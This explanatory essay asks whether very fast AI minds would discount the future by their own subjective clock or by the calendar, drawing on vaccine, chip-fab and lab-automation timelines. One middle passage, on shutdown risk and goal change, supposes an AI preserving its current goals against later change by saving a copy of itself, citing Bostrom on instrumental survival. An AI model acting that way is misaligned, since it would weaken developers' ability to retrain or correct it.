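An argument over whether fast minds would colonize space depends partly on whether they would be impatient by their own clock or by the calendar. A post on the forum LessWrong from about 2011, *subjective relativity time dilation and divergence*, describes hypothetical minds that run a million or a billion times faster than people. To a mind a million times faster, light would seem to travel at 300 meters a second, roughly the speed of a jetliner. Even if factories could produce a new generation of chips in eight hours, a mind a billion times faster would wait nearly a million subjective years for it. The post concludes that such minds would find distant projects less and less worthwhile and would turn inward.

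Several commenters objected that this treats the AI as a person who gets bored. One wrote that an AI with a reason to deal with the slow outside world could simply wait. Another thought the only question was whether the project served the AI's goals in the end. A third denied that subjective time has any natural connection with the discount rate, and expected the rate to depend on how long the machine expected to last and how far ahead it could predict its surroundings better than chance. Impatience can have several causes, some tied to subjective time and others to calendar time.

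Many goals refer to the calendar. An AI told to make as many parts as it can by the end of the year has the same calendar deadline however fast it thinks. If its goal is to make as many parts as possible in total, whenever they come, it has no impatience of its own. A goal could also refer to subjective time, for example by discounting the future per subjective year, and an intelligent agent could have such a goal. Bostrom borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit of a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures except those that will fall on a Tuesday. The man could still be excellent at planning, and his preference is at least as strange as a discount rate per subjective year.

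Language models' answers so far look like calendar discounting. *Utility Engineering* (2025) asked models to choose between $1,000 at once and other sums after delays of one to 60 calendar months. The choices of OpenAI's GPT-4o closely fitted a hyperbolic curve, which falls steeply at first and then flattens, as people's discounting tends to. Running the same model on faster chips doesn't change its weights, so there is no reason to expect it to become less patient when it writes faster.

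It is less clear that the model was expressing any impatience of its own. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025), a model choosing between 20 cents in four weeks and smaller sums sooner wrote that it had no personal preferences and had estimated what people typically choose. Models' accounts of their own reasoning can be wrong, but this one would explain why the curve looks like people's. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) still treats as open whether the curve that fits people also fits language models.

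Training can also give an AI a deadline if the AI comes to care about reward and its rewards stop at the end of an episode (one attempt at a task). Suppose the episode ends after a million tokens. Writing continuously, a model that produces 53 tokens a second reaches the limit in a little over five hours, and one that produces 750 reaches it in 22 minutes. Waiting for an experiment uses no tokens, so it doesn't bring the end closer. If the episode instead ends after five hours by the clock, waiting does use up the time, but the faster model can fit in 14 times as much thinking.

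The risk of shutdown works like a discount rate. If the chance of shutdown is constant at h a year, the AI survives t years with probability e^(−ht), and the expected value of any gain that depends on its survival is multiplied by that probability. Developers who replace a model when its successor is ready do so on a calendar date, so a faster model gets more thinking done by then. But some risks grow with the amount of thinking. If an AI makes a fatal error on average once every thousand subjective years, it has a 37% chance of surviving a calendar year at s = 1,000. Both kinds of risk matter only for gains that require the AI to survive. Bostrom argues that an agent that doesn't value survival for its own sake would usually still want to survive so that it could keep working toward its goal. But a finished machine that makes parts without supervision serves that goal just as well after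 the AI is gone.

An agent may also expect its goals to change, in which case it can't count on its later self to finish the project or to use the result as it would now. Bostrom thinks that for software, which can easily be copied, keeping its goals is in a sense more fundamental than surviving. If developers change the goals by retraining the AI, the timing depends on their schedule, but changes that come from the AI's own thinking follow subjective time and could happen very quickly. Yudkowsky guessed, only half seriously, that the thinking that changed his views over the sixteen years to 2013 would take about twenty days if done in sequence. An AI at s = 1,000 would do twenty days of thinking in about half an hour. It could preserve its current goals by saving a copy of itself before the project, because the copy's goals wouldn't change while it wasn't running.

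A fast thinker is likely to be impatient by the calendar about some things and by its own clock about others. When people have set the goal, the calendar seems the better guess, because they will want the result by a date. The main exceptions are a discount factor that nobody adjusted for speed and changes caused by the AI's own thinking.

### What else the resources could earn

Even a perfectly patient agent can have a reason to turn down a slow project, because the same resources might earn more elsewhere. The return they could earn elsewhere is the hurdle rate, which the project must beat. The LessWrong post relies partly on this when it says that a fast civilization gives up more opportunities by traveling through space. That is true only if the opportunities speed up too. An AI whose only other options were factories and drug trials would give up no more by waiting ten years than a slow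 thinker would.

Yudkowsky's remark about chip factories concerns the hurdle rate. He expected an AI to build them only if its other ways of improving itself stalled before it found a way to do without large factories. The arithmetic supports him as long as quick improvements are available. Suppose a factory would double an AI's computing power in two years, and the AI can instead spend a subjective year on a software change that raises its output by 25%. At s = 100, that takes less than four calendar days. Four such changes in a row take about two weeks and multiply its output by 2.4. The AI can then start on the factory only two weeks late, with more to invest.

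But if the AI runs out of software changes after the third, the factory becomes its best investment. Yudkowsky also notes that the return on faster equipment rises when slow equipment limits everything else, so the quick improvements might make the factory more attractive. His remark is better evidence about the order of investments than about whether an AI would ever make the slow ones. The order also matters only when the investments compete for the same resources. An AI with enough money to hire builders can improve its software while they work.

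Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* estimates that AI algorithms currently double in efficiency every year or less (at least 100% a year), while the computing power that a dollar buys doubles about every two years (about 41% a year). For robots, it estimates a doubling every one to four years (19% to 100% a year). These rates aren't returns on investment, because a whole industry pays for the progress and no single investor collects all of it. But they suggest that software would usually set the minimum return that hardware must offer, though robots at the fast end of their range would match it.

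### An economy that doubles every month

Hanson's world of brain emulations shows how much a rate of return can differ between subjective and calendar time. In an interview on The Jim Rutt Show, he put the typical emulation at about 1,000 times human speed and the economy's doubling time at about a month. Both are rough estimates about a society that may never exist, but the conversion doesn't depend on that. At s = 1,000, a month is 83 subjective years, so the economy grows by about 0.8% per subjective year. Today's economy, which doubles about every 15 years, grows by nearly 5% a year. The emulations' economy would therefore grow faster than any in history by the calendar, but they would experience that growth as slower than people experience growth now.

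The calendar rate determines whether a project with a long wait is worthwhile. Twelve monthly doublings multiply resources by 4,096, so a project that ties them up for a year must return more than 4,096 times its cost. The device, which takes at least two years, would have to return nearly 17 million times its cost, while a project that takes a month need only return double. Hanson therefore expects buildings and equipment to be less durable than ours, because it makes little sense to pay extra today for what a building will do in ten years. He also expects slow transport to greatly discourage space travel. If a trip to Mars took seven months, the cargo would have to be worth 128 times as much on arrival. These minds would stay at home for much the same practical reasons as the post suggests, but they wouldn't have to be impatient.

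How much an emulation saves depends on which clock it discounts by. One that discounts at 1% per subjective year would see a return of 0.8% per subjective year and prefer to spend its money now. One that discounts at 1% per calendar year would save nearly everything. After a calendar year, the saver's money has grown about 4,000 times, and the spender has little left. In a competitive economy, most of the resources would soon belong to agents that were patient by the calendar, even if few agents started out that way. A LessWrong commenter made a similar point about space, that it takes only one agent willing to expand. The argument is weaker for a single AI with no competitors, or one whose owners decide what it may keep.

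Greater speed makes job training a better investment, because learning takes subjective time while skills go out of date in calendar time, as the economy changes. Suppose a profession takes five subjective years to learn. At human speed the economy doubles 60 times before the training ends, so the skills would be useless. At s = 1,000 the training takes less than two days, and the emulation can then work for most of a subjective century before the economy has doubled once. Hanson thinks that emulations much slower than this would see their jobs change mid-career. He also expects minds to become less adaptable with subjective age, so that they have to retire after a century or a few centuries. A typical emulation would therefore spend its whole career within a single month, about the time the economy takes to double.

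### Pausing while the world catches up

A fast AI might avoid a long subjective wait by pausing. One commenter on the LessWrong post wrote that a mind bored with watching a bullet cross the room could go to sleep for a few milliseconds. Software can do this more completely than a person, since an AI that saves its state and stops running does no thinking until someone restarts it. If it stops for the device's year of trials, it skips the hundred subjective years it would otherwise spend waiting at s = 100.

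If the AI discounts by subjective time, sleeping until the gain arrives removes nearly all of the discount. At a speedup of s = 1,000 and a discount rate of 1% per subjective year, a gain one calendar year away is worth 0.00005 of its full value if the AI stays awake, and almost all of it if the AI sleeps. That makes sense for an agent that dislikes the experience of waiting, but it is odd for one that wants metal parts. The same parts arrive on the same day, yet the AI values them twenty thousand times more highly because it was switched off in the meantime. Copies running at different speeds would also disagree, since one at s = 10 would approve a factory that an otherwise identical one at s = 1,000 would reject. A designer who wanted such copies to work together would have good reason to make them all discount by calendar time.

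Costs that run on calendar time continue while the AI is paused. A fast computer reserved for it still costs money while idle, and it loses value. If the computing power a dollar buys doubles every two years, the AI could buy the same computer for about 30% less after a one-year pause. It can recover some of this money by renting out the machine. It also has to pay to store its own state, but over a year that expense is probably small. The AI may lose more from the thinking it gives up, though it loses almost nothing if it has no quick improvements left to make.

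Outside risks also continue while a mind is slowed or paused. Hanson expects retired emulations to live cheaply by running very slowly, but the stability of the civilization around them limits how long they can expect to last. Likewise, a paused AI's developers may replace it, or a competitor may bring out a better device, and the AI can't respond to either until it runs again.

Pausing also doesn't move a deadline. If the AI making metal parts paused during its four months of trial builds, it would notice no delay between finishing the design and seeing the machine run. But it would still lose four months of production and wouldn't break even until the middle of September.

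## Waiting for experiments

The AI making metal parts has to wait four months for its trial builds, however fast it thinks. Kevin Kelly argues in *Thinkism*, a 2008 essay on his blog The Technium, that much of the research people care about involves waits like this one. "Thinkism" is his word for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. He was answering a scenario in which a superhuman AI works out protein folding within hours, emails orders to a dozen laboratories, waits two days for the proteins to arrive, and has the beginnings of advanced nanotechnology within days.

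Kelly argues that problems such as curing cancer or slowing aging need data that nobody has and that only experiments can provide. Experiments on living things take at least days and often years, because nobody can speed up a cell's metabolism. Kelly adds that a simulated cell could run much faster than a real one, but someone would have to check it against real cells, which live at their usual pace.

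The step about missing data is the hardest to dispute. An AI can't deduce the result of a measurement that nobody has made, unless it already follows from something the AI knows. But some problems need no new measurements. DeBardeleben recounts that in May 2026 OpenAI released a disproof, which required no experiments, of a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In other fields, people may already have the data but not have drawn the right conclusion from them. Kelly writes that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new without a collider. That may be true of physicists who have never had one, but today's have decades of recorded collisions that a smarter physicist could study again. Yudkowsky thinks there is a strong case that people learn far less from their evidence than they could.

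Data can also come from observation. Astronomers observe stars they can't alter, and a factory's records of defective parts build up during ordinary production. The AI could learn a good deal about its old machine from such records without delay, but not much about a machine that hasn't been built yet.

Kelly's claim about how long experiments take holds for living things, and he mostly limits it to them. Even there the times vary widely, since some bacteria divide every 20 minutes and a mouse needs weeks to mature. His collider example is different because a particle collision takes far less than a second. Physicists spend their time waiting for someone to build the machine and then for a turn on it.

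The claim about simulations is the weakest if taken as a general rule. Someone has to check a simulation against reality, but not for every use, and existing measurements are sometimes enough. One slow round of checking could therefore support thousands of quickly produced designs.

Kelly concludes that there will be no instant discoveries in "the minute, hour, day or year" after a smarter-than-human AI appears. His premises support this in biology over an hour or a day. Whether they support it over a year depends on how long the AI must wait for experiments, and he gives no figures. He accepts that such an AI would speed up science, perhaps significantly, and rules out only an immediate transformation.

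One reply, *Think Twice* (2013), lists four ways to reduce the waits: run experiments faster, run them more efficiently, run many at once, or choose better ones. Its main historical example is the six years of the Second World War, which it credits with radar, jet aircraft, ballistic missiles, nuclear weapons and general-purpose computers. It estimates that innovation was three or four times faster than before the war, though it calls the exact factor subjective. The estimate is probably too high, because work on radar and some of the others began before the war. Even if it is right, an enormous increase in money, staff and effort made research only three or four times faster, far less than a hundred times.

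### Fields short of instruments and fields short of thought

Yudkowsky divides fields by what limits their progress. High-energy physics has to wait for expensive accelerators, and parts of astronomy depend on space telescopes. If every astronomer thought twice as fast and nothing else changed, he writes, they would just be twice as frustrated about telescope time. Theoretical mathematics is at the other extreme, limited only by how fast mathematicians think. Most sciences are somewhere in between, and Yudkowsky's argument about laboratories closing at night puts them nearer to mathematics.

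A laboratory that closes at night probably has no queue for its equipment, but its research isn't necessarily limited by thinking. It may be limited by manual work, which also stops when the researchers go home. If they spend most of the day pipetting, an AI that thinks a hundred times faster will save them little time unless it also has robots.

Using the idle nights would also help less than the argument suggests. Running an instrument around the clock instead of 40 hours a week could produce at most about four times as many results. Hebenstreit and colleagues give a projected two- to threefold gain from continuous operation in self-driving laboratories, where software chooses the experiments and robots carry them out. A fast thinker could gain more if the equipment also stands idle during the day while people decide what to do next. For example, an instrument that runs five hours a week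 could do more than thirty times as much. But the extra results would come from running more experiments, and a culture that needs three days to grow would not grow any faster.

Yudkowsky anticipates part of this. He points out that people have had little reason to build faster instruments while slow human brains were the limiting factor, and that they would invest more in instruments once those became the limit. He concedes that new instruments take longer to make than new software. He expects a fast thinker to spend time waiting for the physical world, though perhaps not much calendar time.

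### Where the time goes

Latency in experiments has several causes, and they differ in how easily anyone can remove them.

Part of the wait comes from the process being studied. Cells have a maximum growth rate, and a robot can only schedule its work around that. Mechanical wear is also slow. To find out whether a bearing lasts ten years, an engineer can run it hotter or under a heavier load so that it fails sooner. But the result is only useful if the bearing fails the same way it would in normal use, and checking that may require a slow test.

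Another part is the queue for equipment, which faster thinkers could make worse. In the simplest textbook model of a queue, jobs arrive at random and vary in length. If the instrument is busy for a fraction u of the time, the average wait is

u/(1 − u)

times the length of an average job. An instrument in use half the time makes people wait for about one job. If they think faster and send it 80% more requests, it is busy 90% of the time and the wait rises to nine jobs. If they send twice as many, the queue grows without limit until someone starts turning requests away. Supplies can have queues too. During the pandemic, a factory making Covid-19 vaccines waited 4 to 12 weeks for items that suppliers had previously been able to ship within a week, according to GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), a report by the US Government Accountability Office.

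Follow-up is the time it takes for the outcome to happen. Hebenstreit and colleagues surveyed a biomedical researcher who had led a project that measured an effect three months after an intervention. No instrument could have shortened the wait, because the researchers wanted to know the effect at three months. They could have measured something that changes sooner and hoped that it predicted the later effect, but that would have answered a different question.

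Approval takes time because other people have to decide. Hebenstreit and colleagues cite averages of 50 to 138 days for ethics approval and 199 days from preprint to journal publication. Most of this delay could disappear if the reviewers were also fast and had no other papers or applications to review. An agent that only needs to use its own result can skip publication, though the AI making metal parts might still need a safety inspector to approve its machine.

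So a long delay isn't necessarily permanent. Money can shorten queues, and institutions can change their approval processes. The time needed to grow cells and follow up on outcomes is much harder to reduce, and these delays matter most in medicine.

### How much faster biology could go

The 36-month project in the model of Hebenstreit and colleagues took 12.2 months when AI made only the thinking a hundred times faster. The study divides biomedical research into nine tasks: reviewing what is known, forming hypotheses, designing experiments, getting ethics approval, carrying out the experiments, analyzing data, interpreting results, writing the paper and publishing it. Only carrying out the experiments counts as physical work. To choose how much AI speeds up each kind of work, Hebenstreit and colleagues collected 20 reported speedups from 16 publications. The figures fell into a low group,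 which they took as what current AI can do, and a high group, which they took as a guide to much more capable systems. They chose a factor of two for both thinking and physical work in the near term, and factors of 100 for thinking and 25 for physical work for the later systems.

The high speedup figures for thinking come from whole tasks that a computer can finish by itself. One system wrote an encyclopedia-style article in 8 minutes, while human editors report taking 10 to 40 hours. Another took 5 minutes to find which genes were more active in one set of samples than in another, compared with 10 to 12 hours at two specialist facilities.

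The high figures for physical work reflect how many experiments are completed in a given time, rather than how soon each one finishes. In one example, an automated chemistry workflow carried out 688 experiments in 8 days. Each would have taken about half a day by hand, so the workflow was roughly 40 times faster overall. But it handled 16 samples at a time. If every batch was full and the machine never stopped, a batch took about four and a half hours, or about half a working day, so no single result arrived much sooner than it would have by hand. Hebenstreit and colleagues say that robotic systems in general gain mainly from working in parallel and without breaks.

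If a project needs ten rounds of testing and each round depends on the last, a robot that runs 16 tests at once shortens the time to payback only if the extra tests make some rounds unnecessary. The factor of 25 is therefore probably too high for research that has to proceed one experiment at a time.

Hebenstreit and colleagues also asked eight senior researchers about projects they had published in leading journals. These projects had taken 72 months on average, twice as long as the hypothetical project, and about 52 of those months were spent on tasks classed in the study as thinking. If AI did those tasks a hundred times faster and the laboratory work took just as long, the average project would take about 20.5 months, making it three and a half times faster. This estimate is probably optimistic because the 52 months include publication, which was among the slowest tasks and consists largely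 of waiting.

Seven of the eight researchers thought that a 25-fold speedup of laboratory work was an overestimate, and nearly all of them thought the same of a hundredfold speedup in forming hypotheses and designing experiments. One wrote that "the blood sampling of 200 individuals" takes a definite amount of time. Eight people are a small sample, and they were judging AI systems that didn't exist yet. AI has advanced a great deal since the 2025 survey, which is a reason to discount their doubts about hypotheses, but much less of a reason to discount the point about blood sampling.

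### When reasoning is plentiful

DeBardeleben, who works at Los Alamos National Laboratory, starts by assuming that AI is already better, faster and cheaper than people at nearly all scientific work that a computer can do. He calls the result a "scarcity inversion". Hypotheses and analyses become abundant, and the scarce resources become ways to choose among the hypotheses, access to the physical world, evidence good enough to support a claim, and institutions that can take responsibility for a decision.

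He illustrates this with a search for a material that can survive an extreme environment. AI agents propose ten thousand compositions and use simulations to cut them to forty. The program chooses six to synthesize, and the instrument schedule has room to test two. If the agents were ten times faster, the program could start from a hundred thousand compositions but still test only two. Those two might be better chosen, but the instrument would take just as long to test them.

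DeBardeleben considers the obvious objection that better reasoning should also make it easier to choose experiments and check conclusions. He agrees, up to the point where a task needs something that reasoning can't supply, such as a measurement or the authority to accept a risk. This is close to Kelly's first premise, and it is convincing for measurements. Authority is a weaker limit because it depends on what people decide to delegate. DeBardeleben's conclusion also favors institutions like his own, which have unusual instruments and materials, though he says plainly that the laboratories have no such advantage in mathematics.

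Even in mathematics, results can wait to be checked. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that a single internal model had produced after being given about 4,000 open problems. The average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. DeBardeleben expects checking and absorbing such results to become the slow part. This would delay mathematicians who want to understand the results more than it would delay an AI using a theorem, because a computer can check a formal proof before anyone reads it.

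### A vaccine designed in two days

Moderna's Covid-19 vaccine is a good test of how much time a faster designer can save, because the dates are public and the design took little of the time. Chinese authorities shared the genetic sequence of the virus on January 11, 2020. On January 13, scientists at Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) settled on the sequence for a vaccine, according to a Moderna statement reprinted in Pharma's Almanac (2020). The company finished its first batch for human trials on February 7 and shipped it on February 24.

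The first trial in people began on March 16. Phase 3, the large trial that tests whether a vaccine works, began on July 27, according to *SARS-CoV-2*, a review of research on the virus. The US Food and Drug Administration authorized the vaccine for emergency use on December 18, one day after its advisory committee voted in favor (Mezher, 2020, *FDA issues EUA for Moderna COVID vaccine*).

| Stage | Dates in 2020 | Days |
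|---|---|---|
| Designing the vaccine sequence | January 11 to 13 | 2 |
| Making the first batch | January 13 to February 7 | 25 |
| Testing and shipping the batch | February 7 to 24 | 17 |
| Preparing the first human trial | February 24 to March 16 | 21 |
| Early trials, until phase 3 began | March 16 to July 27 | 133 |
| Phase 3 and review | July 27 to December 18 | 144 |
| Total | | 342 |

An infinitely fast designer would have saved two days out of 342, or 0.6%, and the authorization would have come on December 16. Even if the three weeks before the first trial had also been pure planning that an AI could have done instantly, the saving would have been only 23 days, or about 7%.

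Some work later in the year, such as analyzing the results and reviewing the application, also required thinking, but much of phase 3 was unavoidable waiting. Volunteers received two doses 28 days apart, and GAO reports that the trials then monitored people for about two months before the authorization. Those steps account for about 88 of the 144 days. The remaining eight weeks had to cover recruitment, analysis and review. The trial also couldn't measure protection until enough volunteers had caught the virus in their ordinary lives, and faster thinking would not have made that happen sooner.

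The two-day figure is a little misleading, however, because it leaves out the research that made such a quick design possible. NIH says its scientists had worked on the original SARS virus in the 2000s and adapted an existing design to the new virus. Moderna had tested other messenger RNA vaccines on more than 2,000 volunteers in nine trials since December 2015. A fast thinker starting from nothing would have saved much more thinking time, but would also have had to wait for earlier experiments. The calculation applies to an inventor who already has the groundwork and needs to show that the next product is safe and works.

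### Paying to wait less

Faster thinking would have saved little time, but the vaccine still arrived much sooner than any developed before the pandemic. By the end of 2020, the US government had committed about $13 billion to developing, making and distributing Covid-19 vaccines through Operation Warp Speed. GAO found that companies combined or overlapped trial phases and ran some animal studies at the same time as human trials. They also began large-scale manufacturing before they knew whether their vaccines worked, which is why Moderna (2020) could expect to deliver about 20 million doses within two weeks of authorization.

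Companies normally go through the phases in order, partly to limit their financial risk. Each phase is expensive, and its results help a company decide whether to pay for the next. A company that starts the next phase early may waste that money if the current one fails.

The payback model can put a price on this. Suppose the current phase succeeds with probability p, the next one costs c, and starting it early brings the finished product forward by d years. The product earns b a year. Overlapping the phases wastes c whenever the current one fails, and brings in an extra bd whenever the product succeeds. If the current phase is the only one that might fail, overlapping is worthwhile when

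p × b × d > (1 − p) × c.

With an even chance of success, the earlier arrival has to be worth more than the cost of the next phase, and with a one-in-five chance, more than four times that cost. In a pandemic, a few months can be worth many times that amount. They can also be worth a great deal to an agent with a deadline, because it gets d more years of use out of its invention. In the model, overlapping reduces the latency L and raises the expected cost C, so it shortens the payback period only if the invention is valuable enough.

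Some steps still had to happen in order, even with all this money. According to a Moderna development plan (2020), before starting phase 3 the company needed results from the first trial's volunteers after their second dose, a safety report from phase 2, and evidence from animals that the vaccine protected them without making the disease worse. Trial phases can overlap only as far as people are willing to act on incomplete evidence. Moderna didn't have to wait for phase 2 to finish, but it needed some human results before giving the vaccine to many more people.

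### When the experiment won't wait

Sometimes an AI thinks too slowly for the experiment. Automated laboratories increasingly use language models to run experiments, and some steps must happen within seconds. One reaction, for example, has to be stopped after 35 seconds. *Late but Valuable* (Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez, 2026) examines what happens when a model's answer arrives after such a deadline. The laboratory can't pause the process, so its software carries out a preset safe action, such as throwing the sample away.

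They tested this with simulated samples. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 saw a few noisy measurements of a sample and had to decide whether to accept or reject it. Accepting a good sample scored 1 point, accepting a bad one scored −1, and rejecting scored close to 0. In one mode the model answered at once, and in the other it could reason first. In an earlier test without deadlines, where the model could also ask to keep working on the sample, reasoning reduced the average loss from poor decisions by 79%.

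With a deadline of 2.1 seconds, only 45% of the reasoned answers arrived in time. The late answers would have gained an average of 0.25 points over rejecting the sample, five times as much as those that arrived on time. The model evidently took longest on the samples where its reasoning helped most. With the late answers discarded, the reasoning mode gained 0.023 points per decision, compared with 0.048 for the quick mode. When Barazandeh and colleagues repeated the test on 300 new samples, the late answers were again worth more, but the quick mode no longer outperformed the reasoning mode.

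A higher speedup would help directly here. The most valuable answers used more than 400 tokens of reasoning, and none of them arrived within 2.1 seconds. OpenAI advertises 750 tokens a second for its fast service, and writing 400 tokens at that speed takes about half a second. In a comparison of several Claude models, the quick mode of Sonnet 5.5 did best at 2.1 seconds. Opus 5.5 with faster output, which cost twice as much per token, did best from 4 seconds on.

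But some of the delay had nothing to do with how fast the model thought. In one test the clock started when the measurement became available, as it would in a real laboratory. Preparing and spacing out the requests then took a median of 4.6 seconds, so nearly every answer missed the 2.1-second deadline in both modes. Sharing a computer also caused delays. When Barazandeh and colleagues raised the number of simultaneous requests to a small open model from 8 to 56, the machine produced three times as much text, but the share of reasoned answers that met a 45-second deadline fell from 79% to 1%.

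A missed deadline can also slow a project down. If the model answers a few seconds late and the software throws away a good sample as a result, the laboratory has to make another. For a sample that takes a week to grow, that would delay the project by a week.

These simulated decisions were simple enough that a short program could have made every one of them perfectly. This suggests that a model with plenty of time before an experiment can work out what to do about each likely measurement, and leave a program to make the decisions while the experiment runs. The model then has to answer within seconds only when something happens that it didn't foresee.

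## Waiting for things to be built

The AI making metal parts needs only one new machine and can use it as soon as the trial builds are over. But most physical inventions repay their research only when they exist in large numbers. Someone has to make a prototype, build or convert a plant to produce the design, and then put the products into use, often in place of older ones that still work. In the payback formula, the prototype and the plant add to the latency L, and the yearly gain b grows gradually as the new products replace the old stock.

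Designing a computer chip, for example, is nearly all desk work, but making one takes months in a factory that took years to build.

### A chip designer a hundred times faster

Suppose a new chip takes two years of thinking to design. A designer at s = 100 finishes in about a week. A real project would take longer, since design teams also run long simulations that take computer time.

The design then goes to a factory, which builds the circuits on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon, in thousands of steps. Processing a wafer takes about 90 days at the most advanced factories, according to *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a 2026 series by Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving. If the first wafers reveal a mistake, the designer has to correct it and wait another 90 days. At s = 100, each wait lasts nearly 25 subjective years.

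The chip may also need factory capacity that doesn't exist yet. *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, from the research institute Epoch AI, estimates that a major upgrade to an existing factory takes about two years, largely because the new machines take 12 to 18 months to arrive. It estimates that a new leading-edge factory takes four to five years, including permits, other preparation and construction.

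The table combines these figures, in years, assuming two years of design at human speed, half a year in total for two batches of wafers, and four and a half years for a new factory.

| Where the chip is made | Design first, s = 1 | Design first, s = 100 | Design and plant together, s = 1 | Design and plant together, s = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing factory | 2.5 | 0.52 | 2.5 | 0.52 |
| Upgraded factory | 4.5 | 2.52 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
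| New factory | 7 | 5.02 | 5 | 5 |

In an existing factory, the fast designer gets a working chip nearly five times sooner. In the other two cases, the fast designer saves no time if builders start on the factory while the designers are still working, because the factory takes at least as long to build as a human takes to design the chip. Builders can often start early because one factory can make many different chips, but not if the new chip needs a kind of factory that nobody has designed yet.

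Even after a prototype works, many of the chips on the early wafers are defective, so it isn't yet a product. *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing*, by an engineer at a Samsung chip factory in the United States, describes how these defects are reduced. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that does all computer-based office work at ten times human speed.) The staff run wafers, trace the defects to particular steps, adjust the process and run more wafers. For the most advanced chips, this has taken one to two years. AI already helps with the tracing, and the engineer develops models for it. But if each 90-day batch has to wait for the last, only four fit in a year, so instant analysis would help much more if it also reduced the number of batches. Some defects appear only when the factory is processing a thousand wafers a day.

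The engineer estimates that such AI would raise the growth of advanced chip capacity from 14% a year to about 17% or 18% over the next two to three years. Capacity would then double in a little over four years instead of a little over five. The engineer calls this a guess, and one of the figures behind it is unreliable. Only ASML makes the lithography machines that print the finest circuits, and the post gives its output as about 65 machines a quarter in one place and 65 a year in another. The estimate may also be too low if demand for chips is very high, because the 14% is a projection of how much capacity companies will add, which depends on what they choose to spend as well as on how fast they could build.

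Binder is more optimistic and assumes that AI could cut the 90 days of processing to 30. Wafers spend some of those 90 days waiting for a free machine, so a factory could finish them sooner by keeping its machines less busy. But one of ASML's machines costs about $300 million, so few owners would want to leave it idle.

Finished chips also need data centers, which usually take one to two years to build. Spending more can speed up construction here too, and xAI built its Colossus data center in 122 days. But Epoch AI expects lead times to grow by about a year for every tenfold increase in a company's computing power, because the largest expansions also require new power plants and chip factories. It estimates that this would delay the first trillion-dollar computing cluster from about 2030 to about 2035. Part of the delay arises because investors want to see what one expansion earns before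 they pay for the next.

### Replacing what is already in use

Even when a plant is running, an invention doesn't bring its full gain at once, because owners replace their old equipment and buildings gradually. In the United States, equipment typically loses 10% to 20% of its value each year and buildings lose 2% to 4%, according to data in Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion*. These rates are only a rough guide to replacement, because they include obsolescence as well as wear. If owners replaced 15% of their remaining old equipment each year, replacing half of it would take more than four years. Replacing half of the old buildings, at 3% a year, would take 23 years.

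Suppose owners replace their old devices evenly over R years, so that the yearly gain rises in a straight line from zero to b. If they finish before the gains cover the cost, the total gain is the same as if all of b had started halfway through, and the payback period is R/2 longer. The device in the payback model took one year to recoup its cost. If its owners need a year to replace their old devices, it takes a year and a half. If they need four years, it takes 2.8 years, and they still have some old devices at that point. The speedup s has no effect on any of this.

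Owners sometimes replace equipment before it wears out. Suppose an old machine makes a part for $6 in metal, power and repairs. A new machine would do it for $4, but its purchase price adds $3 a part, for a total of $7. The owner keeps the old machine, because its purchase price is already spent. If the new machine could make the part for $2, the total would be $5, and the owner would do better to scrap the old machine immediately. A modest improvement may therefore take years to spread as old machines wear out, while a large one can spread as fast as the factory can build new machines.

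Replacing old equipment also matters less when the stock is growing quickly. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing stock has grown by a factor of about 2.2 a year. At that rate, more than half of the stock is always less than a year old, so a better chip would soon make up most of it even if OpenAI never retired an old one. An algorithm that runs on existing chips needs no new equipment, so its owner can copy it to every machine within hours.

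### Factories that build factories

If AIs and robots also did the building, they could use part of what they built to build faster. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes this feedback loop, which involves the whole industrial base, from one that runs through chip technology.

Hanson expects the output of an emulation economy to double every few weeks, but he expects faster minds to add little to that growth. Both can be true if minds are another factory product. An emulation's hardware cost rises roughly in proportion to its speed, so speeding minds up gives the economy no more thinking per dollar of hardware. Growth depends on how quickly factories can produce more hardware and more factories.

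Today a company can copy a factory but not the people who work in it. Hanson estimated in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* that manufacturing workers as quickly as the economy needed them could by itself double or quadruple the growth rate. He expected a further increase because computers get cheaper faster than the economy grows. His forecast did not require machines to be more intelligent than people.

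Hanson also argued from history. By his figures, the human population doubled about every 250,000 years among hunter-gatherers and every 900 years among farmers, and the industrial economy doubles about every 15 years. Growth therefore sped up about 250-fold and then 60-fold. He wrote that another jump of this size would cut the doubling time to between a week and a month. But dividing 15 years by 250 gives about three weeks, and dividing it by 60 gives three months, so his figures imply somewhat slower growth than that. Two past jumps are also weak evidence for the size of a third.

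Hanson's other basis for the few weeks, the time that factories would need to reproduce their own mass, is easier to examine. Suppose each unit of capital produces a units of new capital a year, the economy reinvests everything, and new capital takes τ years to come into use. The capital that comes into use today is what a smaller economy produced τ years ago, so the growth rate g satisfies

g = a e^(−gτ).

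Binder uses this model in *The AI Industrial Explosion* to show why delays matter more as growth speeds up, and gives the following doubling times.

| New capital per unit of capital each year | No delay | Three-month delay | One-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 253 days | 310 days | 446 days |
| 10 | 25 days | 66 days | 145 days |
| 100 | 2.5 days | 27 days | 75 days |

Without a construction delay, capital that is 100 times as productive makes the economy grow 100 times as fast, but with a three-month delay the economy grows only about 12 times as fast. To double about every four weeks despite that delay, the economy would need capital that produced nearly a hundred times its own value in a year. Hanson's doubling time of a few weeks therefore requires very short construction times as well as productive factories. He expects buildings in that world to be assembled quickly from modular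 units.

### How fast robots and factories could multiply

Estimates based on present-day industry are slower. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, uses 2017 US government tables of what each of about 400 industries buys from the others, along with data on the equipment and buildings each one holds. He assumes that AI and robots do all the work and that nothing else about production changes, then calculates how fast the economy could grow once it concentrated on the industries that reproduce it, such as construction, machinery and metals.

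The first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* adds the costs one at a time. These results are for plants that run around the clock except during maintenance.

| What the estimate includes | Growth rate per year | Doubling time in years |
|---|---|---|
| Free labor, with all output reinvested | 0.85 | 0.8 |
| The cost of robots and computers | 0.79 | 0.9 |
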